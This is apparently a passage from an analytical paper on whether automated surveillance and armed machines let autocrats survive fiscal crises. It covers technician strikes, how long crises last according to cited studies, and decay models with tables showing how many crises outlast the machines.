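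The oil workers stopped most of Iran's production without gaining power for themselves. They elected strike committees but had no strong national organisation. In late December 1978 Khomeini set up a committee to coordinate the strikes and restart production for domestic use. By late January it was supervising almost the whole industry and issuing export permits. Jafari argues in *Fluid History* (2018) that control of the strikes allowed Khomeini to determine the outcome of the revolution. Jafari explains in *Centrality of class independence* that control of oil also gave Khomeini's new revolutionary council the authority to act as a rival government.

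A technicians' strike is therefore most dangerous to a ruler when an organised opposition is ready to use it, because the strikers can disable the ruler's defences and leave the opposition to take over. Without such an opposition, the strikers may settle for more money, as the oil workers did in early October.

Armed machines blur the distinction between technicians and soldiers. The homafaran, Iranian air force technicians who rebelled in 1979, could fight because they worked on a military base and armed allies joined them. Engineers who hold the codes to a fleet of armed drones might not need allies. A ruler could separate the people who repair the drones from those who can launch them, but those with the launch codes would still pose much the same danger as the commander of a palace guard.

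### Ways to reduce the risk

One precaution is to train two teams for every important system. Duplicate teams weaken hold-up, since either can replace the other, and they can check each other's work. But a second staff of 3,000 would raise the invented payroll to $180 million and leave only $15 million for upkeep in the crisis. Duplicating only the few engineers who run the central systems would be cheaper.

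Research on armies suggests that rivalry also has risks. Studies that Dworschak reviews found that splitting forces into rival units to prevent coups tended to cause frustration and make supervision harder, which raised the risk of soldiers changing sides. One study, however, found that moderate splitting lowered that risk. Dworschak's own results suggest that dividing forces by task reduces it. Dividing technicians by task would not prevent hold-up, because a camera team and a drone team could not do each other's jobs.

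Foreign contractors have no families or political allies among the protesters, but they can leave the country, as they did in Afghanistan. Hiring them as insurance against a strike may also make one more likely by angering local staff. In Iran's oil industry, the foreign share of office and professional staff rose from 4 per cent in 1968 to 13 per cent in 1977, and by October 1978 strikers were demanding that foreign employees go home.

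Stored parts protect a ruler from suppliers who raise their prices, as Lahore's contractor did, but someone still has to install them. They help most with simple machines that soldiers or newly trained workers can repair. With complex aircraft, a large stock of parts may only make the remaining mechanics more valuable.

Threats can keep people at work for a while. A ruler might confine technicians to a base or hold their families hostage, and this could be enough to survive a short emergency. At Gachsaran and Aghajari, troops with bayonets delayed the December strike by less than two weeks. Coercion also works better for tasks a guard can check by watching. A guard can see that a technician is at a workbench, but not that the new software will fail later.

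Automated maintenance would reduce the number of people who could strike. Unless it replaced all of them, it would also make each remaining person harder to do without. If software allowed 30 engineers to do the work of 3,000, the ruler could pay each of them $1 million a year for a third of the old payroll. That might satisfy them in a short crisis. But 30 people could agree to stop work far more easily than 3,000, and a foreign state could afford to outbid the ruler for all of them.

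## Whether the crisis outlasts the machines

Whether automation weakens the fiscal check or only delays it depends on whether the machines keep working for longer than the crisis lasts. It also depends on how often crises bring rulers down, since many rulers with ordinary armies survive them.

### How often crises end autocracies

Most autocracies survive their financial crises. Pavlova (2021), in *Authoritarian Regimes and Financial Crises*, found that only 18 per cent of such crises between 1960 and 2010 coincided with the regime's collapse. Collapse here means the ruling group lost power, whether to a democracy or another dictatorship.

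Autocracies are still more likely to change regime in a crisis. In years without one, 3.8 per cent changed regime, compared with 8.1 per cent during currency crises, 11.5 per cent during banking crises and 9.6 per cent during sovereign debt crises, in which a government fails to pay its debts in full and on time. Debt crises lasted 3.92 years on average. At these rates, an autocracy has about a 33 per cent chance of changing regime during a debt crisis of average length, compared with 14 per cent over the same period without a crisis.

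These are raw rates. When Pavlova controlled for economic growth, oil income and type of regime, debt and banking crises were still linked to regime change, but currency crises had no clear link to it. Pavlova does not claim that the crises caused the changes, since political turmoil can also make a financial crisis worse.

In *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown*, Krishnarajan (2018) found earlier studies almost evenly divided between those that link economic crises to instability and those that find no robust link. In Krishnarajan's own tests, long slumps and high inflation did the most damage, while debt, currency and banking crises did less. These results seem to contradict Pavlova's, but Krishnarajan looked at coup attempts, whereas Pavlova counted every way a regime can end, including elections and uprisings.

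Krishnarajan also studied the forcible removal of autocrats from 1875 to 2014. The link between these removals and economic crises was much weaker after the 1960s, and rulers with revenue from natural resources were less vulnerable. Some rulers survived very long recessions. Omar Bongo stayed in power in Gabon through one from 1977 to 1988, and Paul Biya in Cameroon through one from 1987 to 1994.

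Public debt may matter more for rebellions than for protests. *Fiscal Capacity and Revolutionary Destabilization* (Guseinov, Ustyuzhanin and Korotayev, 2026) compared debt with the start of armed and unarmed revolutions between 1950 and 2024. In poor countries, the estimated chance that an armed revolution would begin in a given year rose from 0.09 per cent at the lowest level of debt to 6.8 per cent at the highest. In rich countries, it fell slightly as debt rose. Debt had no clear effect on unarmed revolutions in either group.

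Guseinov and colleagues suggest that poor governments with heavy debts struggle to fund their armies and keep their elites loyal, but did not test this explanation directly. Their data cover both democracies and autocracies, and include revolutions that failed. If the result holds, the ruler of a poor, indebted country has to prepare for armed rebels, and cameras alone would not stop them.

None of this research recorded whether soldiers and police were paid, so it shows how dangerous crises are for rulers but not how much of that danger comes from the fiscal check.

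### How long fiscal crises last

The broadest data come from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Gerling, Medas and colleagues (2017), in *Fiscal Crises*, counted a country as being in crisis in any year when its government met at least one of four conditions:

- it defaulted on its debt or restructured it at a loss to its creditors;
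- it borrowed heavily from the IMF;
- it let inflation rise very high or built up unpaid bills at home;
- it lost the confidence of investors.

They found 436 crises in 188 countries between 1970 and 2015, and the average crisis lasted almost six years. Thirty countries spent more than half the period in crisis.

*The cost of waiting* (Gamboa Arbelaez, Morena Badia and Presbitero, 2025) uses a newer version of the data and reports a similar average, 5.7 years. The average was 6.4 years in low-income countries, 5.3 in emerging economies and 3.4 in advanced ones.

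Defaults on foreign debt last longer still. *External sovereign debt restructurings* (Graf von Luckner, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) covers 279 of them since 1800. The average default lasted ten years and the median seven. Since the Second World War, the average has been 7.9 years and the median five. Governments often needed more than one agreement with their creditors to end a default. Poland needed eight between 1981 and 1994, and its communist rulers lost power in 1989, before the last agreement.

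Some of these averages are probably too low, because Gerling and colleagues at the IMF left out crises that had not yet ended, and long crises are the most likely to be unfinished. They also counted two crises separated by only one calm year as a single crisis, which pushes the figures up.

A bigger difficulty is that a government in fiscal crisis may still be able to pay its enforcers. A ruler may stop paying foreign lenders to keep paying soldiers, and as Pavlova notes, a default frees money for use at home. Nobody appears to have measured how long rulers go without enough money for their police and armies.

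Spending on schools and hospitals gives a rough idea of how deeply a fiscal crisis cuts budgets. Gamboa Arbelaez and colleagues found that in the first five years of crises lasting six years or more, spending per person was 10.6 per cent lower on education and 8.6 per cent lower on health than it would have been without a crisis. Shorter crises had no clear effect. A ruler would probably protect the police before the schools, so a typical fiscal crisis may cut the money for enforcement by much less than half.

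### Comparing decay with recovery

Suppose that enforcement machines fail at a rate of 0.3 a year and that the ruler can afford 35 per cent of their upkeep, as in the earlier example of a budget cut by half. If that money prevents or repairs 35 per cent of the failures, the net failure rate is

0.3 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.195 a year.

After two years 68 per cent of the machines still work, and after five years 38 per cent do. Half have failed after about 3.6 years. Suppose also that the ruler needs half the fleet working to stay above the breaking point.

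The length of a crisis is uncertain, so the calculation needs a distribution. The simplest is the exponential, in which a crisis is equally likely to end in any month, however long it has already lasted. If the average crisis lasts *m* years, the share lasting longer than *t* years is

exp(−*t*/*m*).

If crises last three years on average, about 31 per cent of them outlast the machines. If soldiers stop obeying after six months without pay, 85 per cent of crises outlast their obedience. Under these assumptions, replacing soldiers with machines removes almost two-thirds of the dangerous crises, meaning those that outlast the ruler's means of enforcement.

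Real crises seem to last longer than that, and real soldiers are sometimes more patient. The table keeps the same machines and adds soldiers who wait three years, about as long as Ivorian soldiers tolerated arrears before they mutinied in 2014.

| Source of crisis lengths | Average length | Outlast soldiers who wait six months | Outlast soldiers who wait three years | Outlast the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
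| Invented example | 3 years | 85% | 37% | 31% |
| Debt crises in autocracies (Pavlova) | 3.9 years | 88% | 47% | 40% |
| Fiscal crises in all countries (Gamboa Arbelaez and colleagues) | 5.7 years | 92% | 59% | 54% |
| Fiscal crises in low-income countries (Gamboa Arbelaez and colleagues) | 6.4 years | 92% | 63% | 57% |
| Foreign defaults since the Second World War (Graf von Luckner and colleagues) | 7.9 years | 94% | 68% | 64% |

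With an average crisis length of 5.7 years, more than half of crises outlast the machines. The machines still do far better than soldiers who mutiny after six months, but only slightly better than soldiers who wait three years. The case for automation therefore depends heavily on how long the soldiers would have waited before mutinying.

Whether the crisis outlasts the machines depends at least as much on the type of machine. The next table holds the average crisis at 5.7 years and varies the failure rate and the share of machines the ruler needs. A failure rate of 0.06 is close to the faster estimate for Lahore's police cameras between 2020 and 2022, and a rate of 8 matches that of Afghanistan's Black Hawks in June 2021.

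| Net failure rate per year | Ruler needs 80% of the machines | Ruler needs 50% | Ruler needs 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 52% of crises outlast the machines | 13% | 3% |
| 0.195 | 82% | 54% | 34% |
| 0.3 (no upkeep) | 88% | 67% | 49% |
| 8 | Over 99% | 98% | 97% |

A ruler who relies on a network of simple cameras, only half of which have to work, would get through most fiscal crises, but a ruler who depends on helicopters and has no mechanics to maintain them would get through almost none.

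The exponential distribution fits the data on defaults fairly well. For an average of 7.9 years, it predicts a median of 5.5, close to the actual median of five. But Gamboa Arbelaez and colleagues report that fiscal crises become harder to escape the longer they last, which the exponential does not allow for.

If half of all crises are mild and last two years on average, while the other half are severe and average 9.4 years, the overall average is still 5.7 years. The share that outlasts the machines falls from 54 to 43 per cent, because more crises are short. But a ruler whose machines have just reached the breaking point is probably in a severe crisis, and faces about eight more years of crisis on average, compared with 5.7 under the exponential distribution.

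All these figures assume that the ruler can pay for only about a third of the upkeep throughout the crisis. If enforcement funding fell by a tenth, roughly as education spending did, the invented ruler would have $351 million instead of $195 million, enough to cover 87 per cent of the upkeep after paying the technicians. The fleet would then take almost 18 years to lose half its machines, and only about 4 per cent of crises would last that long. But a cut that small would probably not drive many soldiers to mutiny either.

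### Reaching the breaking point without falling

A ruler whose machines have reached the breaking point does not fall until somebody mounts a serious challenge, and opponents may be divided or unaware of how weak the ruler is. If the yearly risk of falling rises only to the 9.6 per cent that Pavlova found for debt crises, the regime has an even chance of lasting about seven more years.

Pavlova's rates also allow a rough estimate of how much a delay helps a ruler. Suppose that the machines keep the annual risk at its normal 3.8 per cent for the first 3.6 years, after which it rises to 9.6 per cent. A ruler who relies on soldiers faces the higher risk from the start.

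| Length of debt crisis | Chance that the regime ends with soldiers | With machines that last 3.6 years | Over the same period without a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| 5 years | 40% | 25% | 18% |
| 10 years | 64% | 55% | 32% |

In a two-year crisis, the machines remove all of the extra danger to the ruler. In a five-year crisis they remove about two-thirds of it, and in a ten-year crisis less than a third. Delaying the fiscal check therefore also weakens it, and the shorter the crisis, the more it is weakened.

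The table may overstate how much the machines protect a regime, because it attributes all of the extra danger to failing enforcement. A crisis can also end a regime through a lost election or a quarrel among its leading supporters, and working machines would not necessarily prevent either.

A ruler can also fall while almost every machine still works. In Sri Lanka, years of borrowing abroad ended in power cuts and shortages, and protests began in March 2022. On 12 April the government suspended payments on its foreign debt, the first default in the country's history. Protesters later stormed the president's residence, and he fled abroad. Guseinov and colleagues note that the heads of the security forces did nothing to stop this. Events moved so quickly that a camera network would hardly have begun to decay. The president lacked people willing to use force, and only armed machines could have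 replaced them.

### Making the machines last longer

The net failure rate of 0.195 assumes that the ruler always pays for 35 per cent of what the working machines need, so the repair bill shrinks along with the fleet. A ruler who keeps spending the same amount does better. The $105 million that covers 35 per cent of the upkeep for a full fleet covers 70 per cent for a fleet half that size. The share still working after *t* years is then

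0.35 + 0.65 × exp(−0.3*t*).

The fleet now takes 4.9 years to lose half its machines instead of 3.6, and it never falls below 35 per cent of its original size. If crises last 5.7 years on average, 42 per cent of them would outlast the machines, down from 54 per cent. A ruler who could manage with a third of the fleet would never reach the breaking point.

The ruler can also choose where to spend the money. Suppose that 30 per cent of the machines guard the capital. Maintaining them fully costs $90 million and leaves $15 million for the provinces, or 7 per cent of what the machines there need. After five years, all the machines in the capital still work, but only 28 per cent of those in the provinces do. About half the fleet still works, the same as if the ruler had spread the money evenly, but more of the working machines are in the capital, where a crowd could reach the palace.

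Concentrating machines in the capital would protect a ruler against revolts that start there, as most of the mutinies in Dwyer's study did. It does much less against a rebellion that starts elsewhere. In the example, the provinces lose half their machines in 2.6 years, and rebels could then organise, tax and recruit there. Syria's rebels began their offensive in the north-west and reached Damascus 11 days later. Machines are also harder to concentrate if the capital relies on power, fuel or data cables from provinces that the ruler has stopped protecting.

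Technicians can also strip broken machines for parts. Suppose a camera has four main parts, each equally likely to fail. A camera with a dead battery still has a good lens, circuit board and radio, and these can repair three other cameras. If technicians could always match the parts perfectly, the fleet would shrink at a quarter of the rate it would without salvage. With a failure rate of 0.3 a year and no money for spares, losing half the cameras would take about nine years instead of 2.3.

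Real fleets would gain less than this. If batteries cause most of the failures, the broken cameras will contain plenty of good lenses but few of the good batteries that are needed. Stripping machines for parts also takes skilled labour, and technicians can damage parts as they remove them. It works best for large fleets of identical machines, so a ruler who bought different models from several countries to avoid relying on one supplier will find it harder.

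A ruler can best use the delay to find new money, but this can take longer than the machines last. According to the financial newspaper Investment Executive, the credit-rating agency Moody's found that governments that defaulted between 1997 and 2013 stayed out of international capital markets for 5.6 years on average, and that 45 per cent did not return during the period.

The answer also depends on what counts as returning to capital markets. Dias, Richmond and Westfahl (2024), in *Duration of Capital Market Exclusion*, found that governments can return as soon as they settle a default under a loose definition, but may take several years after the settlement under stricter ones. A ruler who needs only a small loan for camera parts may not have to wait for full access.

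The IMF could lend sooner, but its large loans come with a programme to reduce the deficit, and the cuts might include spending on the machines. Gerling and colleagues also found that public debt tends to rise during the first three years of a fiscal crisis and to fall only gradually afterwards. But debt usually falls quickly for rulers who have defaulted only on debts to other governments and official lenders, so they are more likely than others to find relief while most of their machines still work.

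### How opponents can use the time

Opponents also benefit from a delay. Krishnarajan suggests that discontent and mobilisation take time to build, which would explain why long slumps are more dangerous to rulers than short shocks. A ruler with machines may survive the first months of a crisis, when unpaid soldiers might have mutinied, but then face better-organised opponents in the fourth year.

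A long delay is also more likely to include an election. In 128 countries that held at least minimally contested elections between 1952 and 2013, elections held during an economic crisis raised the risk of a coup attempt for the next two to three years, according to Krishnarajan. In autocracies, this seems to be because rulers became more repressive. A ruler could cancel the election, but that might give opponents another reason to act.

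If the opposition grows, the ruler needs more working machines to contain it. Suppose the ruler needs half the machines when the crisis begins, and this share grows by about 10 per cent a year. At the net failure rate of 0.195, the ruler reaches the breaking point after 2.3 years instead of 3.6. Opponents who learn which cameras have failed would shorten the time further.

Crises also recur, and low-income countries averaged 3.4 fiscal crises between 1970 and 2015, according to Gerling and colleagues. A two-year crisis leaves 68 per cent of the machines working. If the ruler repairs only half of the rest before the next crisis, the fleet starts that crisis at 84 per cent and reaches the breaking point 2.7 years into it. Soldiers can also act sooner the second time, as the Ivorian mutineers did, but a ruler who finishes the repairs can at least keep the machines from failing sooner too.

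One clear advantage of machines over soldiers is that losing them does not strengthen the ruler's opponents. Suppose a ruler has a force of 100 and the opponents have 20. If half the ruler's machines break, the ruler is still 2.5 times as strong as the opponents. If half the soldiers leave and a fifth of those who leave join the opponents, the ruler is only 1.7 times as strong, with 50 against 30. If everyone who leaves joins the opponents, they are stronger than the ruler, with 70 against 50.

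A ruler with machines can therefore lose more soldiers before reaching the breaking point, but only as long as rebels or hackers do not capture the machines.

### Three degrees of automation

The fiscal check changes most when machines no longer need people to run or repair them. Much of today's automated enforcement is far from that point.

Where machines mainly watch and people still make the arrests and carry the guns, the fiscal check remains, because the ruler has to pay for both the people and the machines. Surveillance of the soldiers themselves may help the ruler a little, because officers who know that software reads their messages will find it harder to plan a mutiny. If this doubled the time that soldiers go unpaid before they act, from six months to a year, 84 per cent of crises would still outlast the soldiers' patience, compared with 92 per cent before, assuming an average crisis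 of 5.7 years. Watched soldiers can also desert one at a time or stand aside when a crowd arrives, without having to plot together.

When machines do the enforcing and a small staff keeps them running, a fiscal crisis takes longer to constrain the ruler. The delay may amount to a weakening of the check if the crisis is short and the machines are simple, but it may last only weeks for aircraft that need foreign mechanics. Lahore's cameras decayed slowly enough to outlast most crises, but police officers had to act on what the cameras recorded, so a ruler who relied on them would still have a large payroll.

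The technicians can also leave before the machines wear out, and a long-lasting fleet is much less useful to a ruler if they are likely to do so. If there is about a one in ten chance that they leave in each year of a crisis, and enforcement collapses when they do, the share of crises that outlast the system rises from 54 to 60 per cent. If the chance is closer to three in ten, the share rises to about 70 per cent.

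Machines that could maintain themselves would weaken the fiscal check even in long crises. No police force or army appears to have such machines yet. With no technicians to pay, the invented ruler's remaining $195 million would cover 65 per cent of the upkeep and lower the net failure rate to 0.105 a year. The fleet would then take 6.6 years to lose half its machines, and the share of crises lasting long enough for that to happen would fall from 54 to 31 per cent. If the ruler kept spending the full $195 million as the fleet shrank, the fleet would never fall below 65 per cent of its original size.

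A ruler who relied on robots for enforcement would still have to pay the suppliers of chips, batteries and electricity, and the robots could not force a factory in another country to keep delivering. A shortage of money would stop mattering much for enforcement only if machines also ran the mines, power stations and factories, and all of these were within the ruler's reach.
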